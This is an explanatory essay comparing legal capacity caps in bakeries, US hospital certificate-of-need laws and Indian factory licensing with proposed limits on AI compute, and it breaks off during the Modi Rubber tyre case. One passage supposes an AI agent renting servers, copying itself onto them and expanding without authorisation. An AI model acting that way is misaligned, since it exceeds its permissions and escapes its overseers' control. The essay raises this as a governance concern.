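# Legal caps on productive capacity and what they teach about limiting AI expansion

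## What a cap on capacity limits, and what capacity means in AI

A cap is a legal maximum on what a producer makes, what it is able to make, or an input it needs. Governments have capped hospital beds, factory machinery, planted acres and fishing boats, and oil-exporting countries have agreed on ceilings for each other's production. Researchers and some AI companies now propose related limits for artificial intelligence, mostly for safety reasons. A law that barred an AI company from expanding would need to define expansion, because the company could grow in several ways. It could buy more chips, rent them, run the ones it has for longer hours, or find a training method that produces a more capable model on the same machines. A rule that stops one of these can leave the others open.

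### Capacity, output and what a rule can count

A bakery has four ovens that could bake 1,000 loaves a day, but it bakes 800. The 1,000 loaves are its *capacity*, the most it could make in a given period with the equipment it has. The 800 are its *output*, what it actually makes in that period. A cap on capacity at today's level stops the baker from buying a fifth oven but still allows the bakery to bake 200 more loaves a day.

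Official statistics use a slightly stricter definition. The US Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* statistics define capacity as "sustainable maximum output", the most a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough materials available. The Fed estimates it by dividing an industry's production index by the share of capacity that plants report using in surveys. If the index is 100 and plants report running at 80 percent of capacity, then capacity is 100/0.8 = 125. A cap at existing capacity would therefore let that industry raise output by a quarter without buying any machines. Deciding what schedule is realistic also takes judgement. A baker who adds a night shift gets more bread from the same ovens, but whether the bakery's capacity has risen depends on whether night baking counts as normal.

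A cap on a bakery can limit its equipment, inputs, output, or spending on expansion. Ovens stay where they are and an inspector can see them, but a large oven and a small one may both count as one. Flour and gas use can be checked against invoices and meter readings, but a baker who wastes less can grow without breaking the rule. Counting loaves comes closest to measuring the effect on the market, but somebody has to keep checking, and the baker still owns the means to exceed the limit. A cap on spending covers purchases of every kind, but the baker can avoid it by leasing an oven, and if ovens get cheaper, the same budget buys more capacity.

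Which of them makes sense depends on why the government wants a cap. Many American states require hospitals to get permission for new beds, hoping to hold down medical spending. Farm programs and oil cartels restrict supply to support prices. Limits on fishing fleets are meant to conserve fish, because too many boats can deplete a sea that nobody owns. Indian officials licensed factory capacity to steer scarce capital toward the industries they preferred. Safety, the usual reason for capping AI, fits this pattern least well, because the harm people fear often doesn't depend on how much is made. A single AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous even if its owner rarely used it.

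### The vocabulary of caps

Suppose a town limits its bakeries to 100 ovens in total. It will probably begin with a *threshold*, a size above which a rule applies. The threshold forbids nothing by itself, but it might require bakeries with more than three ovens to register. The town then needs a *baseline*, the starting figure from which it calculates each producer's permitted amount. If the baseline is the number of ovens each bakery had on 1 January, a baker who hears of the plan in November has a good reason to buy more ovens in December. The town uses the baseline to set each bakery's *quota*, the share of the total that one producer may have, say 12 of the 100 ovens. *Grandfathering* exempts what existed, or already had approval, when the rule began, so a shop with nine ovens keeps all nine even if the new limit for a single shop is six.

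Bakers will respond to the cap by splitting and substitution. *Splitting* means dividing one project into parts that each stay below a threshold, as when a baker who wants six ovens opens two shops with three each so that neither has to register. *Substitution* means growing by adding inputs that the cap does not count, as when a baker keeps the same number of ovens and hires a night shift. Existing permits also gain a *scarcity value*, the price a permit sells for because the town issues no more of them. If a new oven costs $10,000 and a permitted one sells for $30,000, the buyer is paying $20,000 for the permit.

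### Growing around a frozen input

How much does a cap hold back a firm that can substitute? A small model gives a feel for the numbers. Let output be the square root of the capped input times the free input, with ovens as the capped input and labor as the free one:

output = √(ovens × labor)

Ovens and labor both start at 100, so output is √(100 × 100) = 100. The town then freezes ovens at 100. To reach an output of 200, the baker needs √(100 × labor) = 200, which gives labor = 40,000/100 = 400. Doubling output therefore takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Small increases take much less extra labor. Baking 10 percent more bread needs only 21 percent more, since √(100 × 121) = 110.

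If a unit of either input costs $1, the bakery spends $200 at the start. Producing twice as much would cost $400 in total if the baker could expand both inputs, but under the freeze it costs $500, a quarter more. At that level of output, one more oven would replace about four units of labor, so permission to add an oven is worth roughly $3 on top of the oven's own price of $1. This is scarcity value again, and it rises as the firm expands output under the cap.

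How much a freeze on ovens limits output depends on how well labor can replace them. If each oven needs exactly one worker, extra workers add nothing and output cannot grow. If the two inputs replace each other one for one, so that output is half their sum, the baker can double output by raising labor to 300. This costs $400, the same as unrestricted growth would have. The square-root case lies between these extremes. Where a real industry falls on this range is an empirical question, and people disagree about the answer for AI.

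### What AI is made from

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI, which skilled people combine: data, algorithms, and *compute*, the computing power that specialized chips supply. A company first feeds data through a model for weeks or months until the model acquires its abilities, a process called a *training run*. It then runs the finished model for users, which engineers call *inference*. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, each called a *FLOP*.

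Compute is the easiest of these inputs for regulators to count. Sastry and colleagues explain that large AI installations are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They also note that sellers can withhold chips, that computing power is easy to measure, and that a handful of firms dominate the key steps in chipmaking. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

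Compute can be measured in several units, and they do not grow at the same rate. According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon and Anthropic's data center at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick), about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, and a capital cost of $35 billion. A law could cap any of the three. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a little under ten times as much. Its computing power, in H100-equivalents, grew about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. A law that allowed a tenfold increase in megawatts would have permitted this entire 17-fold increase in computing power.

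The same estimates show how much the baseline date matters. OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, so a freeze at the year-end level would have allowed it four and a half times as much compute if the legislature had acted a year later. A quota set as a share of the world's AI compute can also allow rapid growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so a company under such a quota could have tripled its own compute that year.

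Ownership further complicates the count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A rule against building data centers would affect both companies mostly indirectly, by limiting what their providers could rent to them. To enforce a rule about use, regulators would have to examine the rental contracts.

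Chips and training runs differ much as capacity and output do. Chips set how many operations a company can perform per second, while the size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is a trillion operations), which is equivalent to five H100s. At full speed, five H100s would need more than 600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 could in theory have done it in about sixteen hours. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that 10²⁶ FLOP has become a "standard for additional scrutiny". It is therefore a threshold, which a company may cross if it accepts certain duties. Even a true cap on the size of training runs would not limit how many runs a company makes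 or how many customers it serves. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and half to inference.

The remaining measure is spending, which covers both owned and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. But a limit in dollars would loosen every year even if no one amended it, because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

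### Better algorithms as the free input

The AI industry's counterpart to the night shift is *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of AI capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers often express it through "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times. Much of the gain may come from better data, so "algorithmic" is a loose label. Effective compute rises in direct proportion to efficiency, not with its square root, so at the guessed rate a company whose compute was frozen would have ten times as much effective compute after a year.

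AI models can become more capable without larger training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models, some of them among the most capable in the industry, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Developers can also use *distillation*, which trains a new model on the answers of an older one. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers improves the result without further training. *Fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training for a particular purpose, typically needs less than 1 percent of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

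A company with its chips frozen may not be able to keep progressing indefinitely through better algorithms, because some improvements bring large gains only at scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A company that could not enlarge its runs would miss gains of this kind. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their own progress. New algorithms also take compute to discover, so a tight enough cap would slow the search for them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimated what fraction of a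 catalogue of past advances researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This evidence suggests that compute and algorithms can substitute for each other rather well, though probably not without limit.

A legislature could try to avoid the problem by capping capability itself, which is the closest AI equivalent to a cap on output. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The difficulty is then choosing how to measure capability. One option is *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement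 learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could hold its loss constant and put its effort into reinforcement learning.

### Companies that build and systems that acquire

When a company adds chips, improves its algorithms or spends more, a regulator at least knows whom to inspect. But an AI system could also expand by acquiring resources for itself. An AI agent with a payment account and access to a cloud provider might rent servers, copy itself onto them and pay the rent from money it earned, without anyone deciding that it should. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. One is the release of autonomous AI models, which Barnett lists separately from the release of dangerous models in general and rates almost impossible to reverse.

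Regulators would struggle to detect such growth under rules written for companies. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, Barnett notes, but a cluster of only a few can run it, and the files for the largest openly available models total about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A system could spread from one small rented cluster to fifty without starting a training run or building a data center.

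Whether a company or an AI system is expanding depends on which one controls the new capacity, and that is not always clear. If a company's AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 chips on instruction, the company has expanded, but if the agent rents servers nobody asked for and keeps them running for its own purposes, the AI system has expanded. When AI does research for its developer, the expansion is the company's because the company keeps the results, even though McCandlish expects such research to speed up progress without much larger training runs. A cap on a company can be enforced through permits and fines. An AI system has no legal standing to hold a permit or pay a fine, so a limit on what it acquires has to bind the people who operate it or the businesses that sell to it.

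## Hospital beds and scanners: certificate-of-need laws in the United States

In most American states, a hospital that wants to expand must first obtain a *certificate of need* by persuading a state agency that the public needs what it plans to build or buy. About two-thirds of states require these certificates in health care, according to Cavanaugh (2026) in *CON Quarterly*, a newsletter from a legal group that opposes these laws. Taxi firms, moving companies and power plants face similar requirements in some places, but health care is the most prominent use.

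The laws set thresholds, and when a project crosses one, officials decide whether it goes ahead. The laws don't usually cap total capacity, but officials work from numerical standards that can act much like a cap. In the late 1970s, federal guidelines allowed at most four general hospital beds per thousand people. *Health Planning* (Potetz, 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the number's rough origin. In 1976, the National Academy of Sciences found that the country had 4.4 beds per thousand, cited general agreement that this was too many, and recommended a 10 percent cut.

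### Why a built bed becomes a filled bed

Supporters of the laws thought hospitals would build too much if left alone. Unlike a hotel with too many rooms, a hospital with too many beds often didn't lose money in the 1970s, because insurers generally paid hospitals according to their costs. As late as 1980, patients paid only 9 percent of hospital costs themselves, according to Potetz. Doctors decided which patients went where and had little reason to think about price, so hospitals competed for doctors with modern buildings and the latest machines, even when a neighboring hospital already had them.

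Milton Roemer and Max Shain argued in 1959 that when patients are insured, more beds lead to more hospital stays, an idea often shortened to "a built bed is a filled bed." Later estimates of the effect were smaller. Potetz cites one in which 10 percent more beds per person raises hospital use by about 4 percent. At that rate, if a town had 1,000 beds, with 750 full on an average day, adding 100 beds would raise the number of full beds to 780 and leave 70 more beds empty.

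According to the estimates Potetz gives, an empty bed costs 20 to 65 percent as much as a full one, so the 70 extra empty beds cost as much as 14 to 45 full ones. Insurance premiums and taxes cover most of this, so many people who never use the hospital help pay for it.

### From New York's law to a federal mandate

The federal government paid for much of the hospital construction, funding about 496,000 beds through the Hill-Burton program between 1946 and 1974. New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964, and 24 states had one by 1974.

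Congress first tried a financial penalty. Section 1122 of the Social Security Amendments of 1972 let states sign agreements to review hospital projects. If a hospital went ahead with a project the state had rejected, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for the elderly and the poor, would not reimburse the interest and depreciation on it. The hospital kept its license and its other payments. A certificate-of-need law was harsher, since a hospital that ignored it could lose its license. Potetz writes that some states preferred the milder rule because a review board might be more willing to reject a project when the penalty was smaller.

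In 1974 Congress passed the National Health Planning and Resources Development Act, which threatened to withhold federal health funds from states without a certificate-of-need law. By 1982 every state except Louisiana had one, but in October 1981 only 12 states fully complied with the federal requirements. The government never imposed the act's sanctions, even when Utah, Idaho and New Mexico repealed their laws in the early 1980s (Hellinger 2009).

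The economic argument changed in 1983, when Medicare began to pay hospitals a flat amount for each diagnosis, so extra costs no longer brought extra payment. Congress repealed the mandate in 1986, and eleven states had ended their programs by 1990, according to *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a research review with funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association.

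How many states still have such a law depends on what one counts. *Certificate of Need* (Slivinski and Mitchell, 2026), a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, says that 39 states require a certificate for at least one health service. But Arizona, Minnesota and New Mexico require it only for ambulances, and Indiana and Ohio only for nursing homes. Thirty states require a certificate for four or more services.

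### What counts as an expansion

A state must also specify which kinds of growth need a certificate. The National Academy for State Health Policy's *50-State Scan Shows Diversity of State Certificate-of-Need Laws* counted 35 state programs in 2020 and sorted them by the events that trigger a review.

Opening a new facility requires review in 34 of the 35 states. This is the easiest event to define because a new hospital needs a license anyway. Relocating beds or a whole facility requires review in only 15 states.

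Twenty-seven states review changes in the number of hospital beds, which Potetz describes as commonly counted in two ways. "Set-up" beds are those ready for a patient. The number of licensed beds often reflects the building's square footage, whether or not the space is furnished. A hospital with 300 licensed beds and 240 set-up beds could therefore set up 60 more and take in more patients without changing its licensed capacity. Fifteen states review the conversion of beds from one use to another.

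Twenty-four states review new services, so their laws cover growth that requires little construction, such as a heart surgery program in existing operating rooms. Under the federal rules of 1981, states had to review any new service that would cost $250,000 or more a year to run.

In 20 states, a hospital needs a certificate to spend above a dollar limit, whatever it buys. The limits ranged from $1 million to $10 million in 2020. A fixed dollar limit gets stricter as prices rise, because more ordinary projects cross it, so legislatures have to keep raising it. The 1981 federal rules raised the limit for construction from $150,000 to $600,000. In February 2025, New York proposed raising its limit for general hospitals from $15 million to $30 million, according to *The certificate-of-need updates that shaped 2025* in Becker's ASC Review.

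Sixteen states review purchases of major medical equipment, such as scanners. South Carolina gave up most of this control through a 2023 act, which kept the equipment and spending triggers for review only for nursing homes (South Carolina Legislative Audit Council, 2026).

Maryland's rules show how detailed such a definition can be. The state has a spending limit, but a hospital may exceed it for construction if the resulting "increase in patient charges or hospital rates" totals no more than $1.5 million over the life of the project's debt. The Maryland Health Care Commission, which runs the program, requires at least 45 days' notice and a signed statement to this effect. The exception fits the law's purpose, because a state trying to hold down what patients pay has less reason to stop a building that donors pay for.

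Maryland also lets some facilities add a few beds without a certificate. The commission calls these "waiver" beds or "bed creep". Acute general hospitals don't qualify. A nursing home may add ten beds or 10 percent of its licensed capacity, whichever is less, if at least two years have passed since it opened or last changed its capacity. The allowance is ten beds or 40 percent for rehabilitation hospitals and some other facilities. A nursing home with 60 beds could add six, wait two years and add six more, if it also met the conditions in the state's health plan. A rehabilitation hospital with 25 beds could go to 35 in one step.

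### Growing outside the rule

The triggers covered construction more fully than equipment. According to Potetz, states in 1979 reviewed about 90 percent of new hospital construction and 60 percent of modernization spending, but only 25 percent of equipment purchases. A hospital that could not get permission for a new wing could therefore often still buy machines.

Salkever and Bice (1976) estimated that certificate-of-need laws did not reduce the total amount hospitals invested, but led them to add fewer beds and put more money into new services and equipment. In a 1979 book, they used state-level data from 1968 to 1972 to estimate that the laws had reduced the growth in beds by 5 to 9 percent and the days patients spent in hospital by 2.5 to 9 percent. The value of hospitals' assets per bed rose.

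Salkever and Bice offered two explanations. The first was that the laws and the officials who applied them concentrated on beds. The second was that hospitals had financial reasons and internal pressure to expand in some direction. Salkever and Bice warned against extending the controls to everything a hospital buys, because officials would then have to review large numbers of small projects.

Potetz accepts that the reasoning is sound but doubts the result. Few states had a law between 1968 and 1972, and every program was new. Hospitals take years to plan and build, so much of the construction in those years came from decisions that no agency had reviewed. Several states were also regulating hospital charges, which the study did not take into account. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but the rules still had a gap that made substitution possible, and Potetz herself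 lists it among the program's weaknesses. Some states did not review services that needed little capital but cost a lot to run, such as open-heart surgery, and a hospital could expand by hiring more nurses.

Providers in Alaska could also avoid review by leasing space and equipment, according to the sponsor of a bill in the state legislature. The sponsor complained that the state's law covered only providers who spent at least $1 million on a new building, a change in the number of beds or a new kind of service.

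Equipment could also go into buildings the law did not cover. The federal rules Potetz describes applied to hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient surgery centers and rehabilitation facilities. Doctors' private offices were not on the list, so a group of doctors could in principle install a scanner that a hospital needed permission to buy.

The economist Fred Hellinger concluded in 1976 that hospitals also rushed to build before a law took effect, according to the Institute for Justice's *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies*. Potetz doubts this because construction takes so long that a rush to beat the law would mostly have appeared in hospital accounts well after the law had passed. She thinks it more likely that a burst of hospital spending led legislators to act.

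Grandfathering had much the same effect without any rush. In the first two years of Massachusetts's law, almost all hospital spending on construction and equipment was exempt from review because the projects were already under way. Over the next three years, most of the spending went to projects that the state had approved in those first two years, while it was still working out its standards. The law therefore took about five years to govern most of what hospitals built.

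A dollar limit also gives hospitals a reason to split projects to stay under it. Potetz does not list splitting among the program's problems, but the evaluations she reviews measured hospitals' total investment, which would not reveal it.

### Whether the laws reduced beds or costs

The larger studies that followed Salkever and Bice found even less effect. Frank Sloan used state data from 1963 to 1978 and found no effect on beds, hospital assets or hospital use. The federal health planning bureau commissioned the consulting firm Policy Analysis to evaluate the laws. Using data from 1963 to 1976, the firm reached a similar result for beds and investment. It also visited the programs and graded their strictness. Hospital spending grew faster in the states with strict programs, though perhaps only because states with fast-growing costs had adopted stricter rules. By contrast, Paul Joskow studied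 a sample of hospitals in 1976 and found 6 percent fewer beds, for the same level of use, in states that had certificate-of-need laws, regulation of hospital rates, or both.

Potetz concluded in 1982 that the available evidence did not support the claim that certificate-of-need laws had limited hospital investment or costs. Direct control of hospital charges seemed to work better. Between 1976 and 1980, hospital spending per person rose 48 percent in states that set hospital rates and 68 percent in the others. Studies of CT scanners, which build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays, similarly found that certificate-of-need laws alone had no measurable effect on the scanners' spread, but that hospitals used them less in states that combined several strict controls.

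Nursing homes may have been an exception. *Regulating the Bed Supply in Nursing Homes* (Feder and Scanlon 1980) analyzes how states used certificates of need to restrict nursing-home beds. Medicaid paid for about half of all nursing-home care, which took up 39 percent of the program's budget in 1977. A state that allowed another nursing-home bed could therefore expect to pay for much of its use. Hospital reviews began with local boards, which had little reason to refuse a new hospital wing because their communities got the wing while insurers and taxpayers elsewhere shared the cost. State agencies overturned only about 4 percent of the boards' recommendations. Agencies approved 93 percent of all applications in the year to June 1980, and hospitals won approval more often than nursing homes. But approval rates are a poor measure of a law's effect, since a hospital that expects a refusal may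 never apply.

More recent research partly supports Salkever and Bice on beds. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2025) conclude in an earlier version of their review, *How Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Affect Hospitals?*, that most studies find fewer beds where the laws apply, both in total and at the average hospital. One of these studies followed the same Tennessee hospitals from 1980 to 1984, so its result reflects the laws slowing growth at existing hospitals rather than a lack of new ones. Some studies found otherwise, including one that associated the strictest laws with more beds per person. According to the National Academy for State Health Policy, 22 states waived certificate-of-need requirements when Covid-19 arrived in 2020 so that hospitals could add beds quickly.

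The two sides draw different conclusions about spending and quality from largely the same research. In Slivinski and Mitchell's tally of 448 statistical tests, 53 percent linked the laws to a bad outcome, such as higher spending or worse care, and 12 percent to a good one. Of the 45 tests of spending per service, 60 percent showed higher spending under the laws and 7 percent showed lower spending. In an earlier tally by Mitchell, 51 percent of results were unfavorable to the laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that a legislature considering repeal could read that result as almost even odds that nothing would improve.

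A tally also depends on what its compilers consider a good outcome. Hellinger saw the early investment he reported as a failure of the laws. The Institute for Justice, which opposes them, counted it as positive because patients briefly had more access to care.

More seriously, many of the tests simply compare states with and without the laws, and these states differ in other ways. Slivinski and Mitchell, for example, compare the most rural counties in poorer states and find 21.5 hospitals per 100,000 people where new hospitals need no certificate and 7.4 where they need one. But thinly populated places need more hospitals per person, because patients can travel only so far. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a 2019 report by the firm Ascendient that found no difference in the number of hospitals relative to land area.

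Studies of repeal avoid part of this difficulty because they compare the same state before and after the change. Slivinski and Mitchell count 42 studies of repeal or reform, of which one found worse outcomes, 13 found outcomes that were no worse, and the rest found an improvement. James Bailey and Shishir Shakya used data from 1980 to 2020 to estimate that repeal lowered health spending relative to the size of a state's economy by 7.6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Study Links Certificate-of-Need Repeals to Lower Health Spending* (2026). Courtemanche and Garuccio agree that this kind of evidence is better, but note that many of the studies rest on a single event, such as Pennsylvania's repeal in 1996, and that older methods tend to overstate how certain their results are. They see little evidence that the laws raise prices. The research gives fairly strong grounds for rejecting the original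 claim that certificates of need save money, but it is less clear how much a state would save by repealing them.

### Existing hospitals and their rivals

A certificate-of-need law applies to existing hospitals as well as newcomers, but when someone applies to open a competing facility, an existing hospital can ask for a hearing and argue that the public doesn't need the new facility. Critics call this the "competitor's veto". Of the 38 states whose rules Courtemanche and Garuccio examined, all but six allow others to intervene. In Connecticut, the agency must hold a public hearing if "three or more individuals" request one in writing.

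A hearing takes time and money even if the applicant wins. In 2011, a North Carolina consulting firm said that a hospital would pay at least $27,000 for help with an application and a public hearing, and that fees for an appeal could reach $300,000 (cited in Courtemanche and Garuccio). Kentucky has the most detailed record of what happens when rivals object. Jaimie Cavanaugh and Matthew Mitchell, both critics of the laws, studied 262 applications there from January 2019 to May 2023. Among those that went through a formal review, the state denied 16 percent when nobody objected and 57 percent when somebody did. Unopposed decisions took 5.4 months on average, and opposed ones took 10.2 months.

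These numbers probably overstate the power of an objection, because existing hospitals choose which applications to fight and may pick the weak ones. But denial rates can understate that power, because some applicants give up. West Virginia denied only 4 percent of applications in the period one study covered, but applicants withdrew another 17 percent because competitors opposed them. Sometimes the two sides settle, and the newcomer agrees to stay out of the existing hospital's territory. Slivinski and Mitchell note that antitrust law would forbid such a deal outright if the state's process did not protect it.

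The numerical standards can help existing hospitals too. Under some formulas, the agency must refuse a newcomer if existing facilities are not busy enough, so a hospital can keep out competitors by leaving some of its capacity idle. Potetz described the opposite incentive in 1982. Where a radiation or surgery unit had to treat a minimum number of patients to count as necessary, the hospital had a reason to treat patients who didn't need treatment.

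Hospitals defend the laws on several grounds. *Certificate of Need Reform* (Mitchell and Cavanaugh, 2025) lists five common arguments, the first of which is still that hospitals would otherwise buy expensive and unnecessary equipment. The most important argument today concerns patients who can't pay. Hospitals must treat emergencies regardless of insurance, and Medicaid often pays less than the care costs. Hospitals cover these losses with profits from other work, such as orthopedic surgery. An outpatient surgery center can take the profitable patients and leave the rest, and a struggling hospital might then close a department or shut down. On this view, the profits that hospitals keep because they are protected from competition pay for care that the public would otherwise have to fund another way.

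The evidence for this defense is thin. A study summarized in the Mercatus Center's *Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Increase Indigent Care?* found no statistically significant increase in unpaid hospital care, even where states required certificate holders to provide charity care. The Mercatus Center generally favors free markets, but the hospital-funded review offers little support for the defense either. Courtemanche and Garuccio find no clear sign that the laws make hospitals more profitable, and without extra profit hospitals have no extra money for charity care. They add that almost nobody has studied whether the laws prevent hospital closures, the claim on which the defense mostly depends. Defenders have a better case on the safety of care outside hospitals. Most studies of outpatient procedures find better quality under the laws, perhaps because the approval process keeps out badly prepared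 clinics.

### Federal money for repeal

The federal government once threatened to withhold money from states without certificate-of-need laws, but now it rewards states for giving them up. The $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program, which runs from 2026 to 2030, scores states partly on their policies, including these laws. Mississippi, Iowa, Connecticut, Tennessee and Nebraska promised in their applications to make changes, according to *Federal scoring system spurs state action on certificate-of-need laws* (2026), from HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers. Iowa's legislature has since passed *House File 2635* (2026), which revises the state's review process. Some states acted earlier, including Montana, which repealed its requirements for everything except long-term care in 2021, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *CON Quarterly*.

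Tennessee's hospitals disagreed about repealing the state's certificate-of-need laws. The state hospital association warned in 2024 that drastic changes would close hospitals, but its representative told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the association was "neutral" on repeal, HFMA reports. Sam Hazen, the head of HCA Healthcare, a Nashville hospital company, pushed for repeal, arguing that the laws now raise the costs they were meant to control. The legislature approved a bill to end the requirement for general acute care hospitals. Tennessee had promised the federal government changes by January 2027, but its law does not exempt new acute care hospitals until July 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Tennessee's Hospital Rule Changes Trail Its Federal Grant Pledge* (2026).

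## Factories in India: licensed capacity and the tyre maker that doubled its output

From 1952 until 1991, a company in India that wanted to build or enlarge a large factory usually needed a license from the central government. The license named a product and an annual quantity, such as 400,000 tyres, which officials called the factory's *licensed capacity*. Many companies made much more than their licenses allowed. A parliamentary committee wanted to know how one of them, a tyre maker in northern India called Modi Rubber, had produced almost twice its licensed capacity, and why the government had then raised the limit to match.

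### Why planners licensed capacity

India's planners set capacity targets for each industry in successive Five Year Plans and used licenses to steer private companies toward them. The Government of India's *Statement on Industrial Policy* (1991), which ended most licensing, still accepted the original reasoning. In 1956 capital was scarce and India had too few entrepreneurs, so the state took direct responsibility for industrial development.

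Foreign currency was scarce too. In *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy*, a December 1966 review for India's Planning Commission, the economist R. K. Hazari found that imports made up more than 60 percent of the cost of the equipment companies proposed to install. A factory making luxuries could therefore use up currency that a fertilizer plant needed. Officials also hoped licensing would prevent monopolies, protect small firms from large ones, help new entrepreneurs and spread industry across the country.

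Hazari thought the planners had a good case at first, because markets could not have industrialized a country with so little infrastructure. Licensing had encouraged companies to invest, since a license came with an implicit promise of little competition. Industry also spread out somewhat. The share of approved investment going to Maharashtra and West Bengal, the two most industrial states, fell from 46 percent in 1959 to 29 percent between 1964 and mid-1966. But Hazari judged the regional gains moderate at best and doubted that licensing had done much to direct investment where the planners wanted it.

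### What counted as an expansion

*The Industries (Development and Regulation) Act, 1951*, the licensing law published on India Code, applied to factories in listed industries that had at least 50 workers if they used power, or at least 100 if they didn't. Owners had to register existing factories. Opening a new factory, making a new kind of product or carrying out a "substantial expansion" required a license. The government exempted small new factories from licensing, but not expansions at factories that already had a license.

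Section 13 defines a substantial expansion as one that "substantially increases the productive capacity of the undertaking" or virtually amounts to a new undertaking. It excludes any expansion that is "normal to the undertaking" given its nature and circumstances. The definition contains no number, so officials treated an addition of more than 10 percent to licensed capacity as substantial until October 1966, when they raised the limit to 25 percent. For a factory licensed to make 400,000 tyres, the change raised the permitted addition from 40,000 to 100,000.

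The definition also refers only to capacity, not output. In principle this made little difference, because a license was supposed to state the most a factory could make. Modi Rubber's license specified 400,000 tyres a year "on the basis of the maximum utilization of the Plant and Machinery", as Chief Justice Sinha noted in *Modi Rubbers Ltd. vs Union Of India* (2002). In practice this was the capacity the company had permission to build, and the machines could sometimes make more.

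In 1973 Parliament amended the law to require officials to write a capacity figure into the certificates of older factories that had only registered. Officials had to consider the capacity the owner had declared, recent production, exports, any idle capacity and the factory's best year of the previous three. A company that had run its machines hard could therefore receive a higher official capacity than a more cautious rival with the same equipment.

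From 1970, the government also gave companies general permission to produce 25 percent more than their licensed capacity. A 1976 government notice added the condition that the extra production must not increase demand for scarce raw materials. It was unclear whether this permission raised the licensed capacity itself or only excused the excess, and the answer was later worth several million rupees to Modi Rubber.

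Under the Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1969, large companies also needed separate approval for any expansion that raised their assets or output by 25 percent or more. The Act covered companies whose assets, combined with those of connected companies, were at least 200 million rupees, and smaller companies that dominated their market. In 1982 Parliament changed the test for companies with a licensed capacity to measure the increase in that capacity instead.

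A company could be expanding in the eyes of the law even if its tonnage stayed the same. Bengal Saws and Steel Products had a license to make 1,080 tonnes a year of steel strip for razor blades. It wanted to switch from carbon steel to stainless steel while staying within 1,080 tonnes, and it argued that it would need no new machinery. Stainless strip was worth more, so the value of its production would rise by over 25 percent. Justice Aggarwal ruled in *Bengal Saws And Steel Products Ltd. vs Union Of India* (1984) that the switch was a substantial expansion and needed approval. The company's parent already held three-quarters of the country's licensed production of razor blades, and the judge feared that the switch would drive out the remaining competitors.

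### Modi Rubber's extra tyres

Modi Rubber got its license in March 1972 and began commercial production in November 1974. In May 1976 it applied to expand by 200,000 tyres a year, but it raised production long before the government decided on the application. Between November 1976 and June 1977 it made 50,000 tyres a month, a rate of 600,000 a year.

The company was open about this. In July 1977 it told the industry ministry that it had lost 98.7 million rupees in its first two years and had since become more efficient without adding capital equipment. It asked the ministry to approve the 600,000 and allow the usual 25 percent on top, which would have let it make 750,000.

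In February 1978 the ministry demanded to know why it should not penalize Modi Rubber. The company replied that the general permission already entitled it to 500,000 tyres, and that the government had implicitly accepted that figure when it approved the company's agreement with a foreign partner. It attributed the output above 500,000 to better technology and to working all 365 days of the year. The ministry concluded that the licensed capacity was plainly 400,000 and that the company had broken the conditions of its license. It imposed no penalty, and production continued to rise.

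| Year | Tyres made | Compared with the license for 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–78 | 619,800 | 55 percent above |
| 1978–79 | 686,900 | 72 percent above |
| 1979–80 | 764,947 | 91 percent above |

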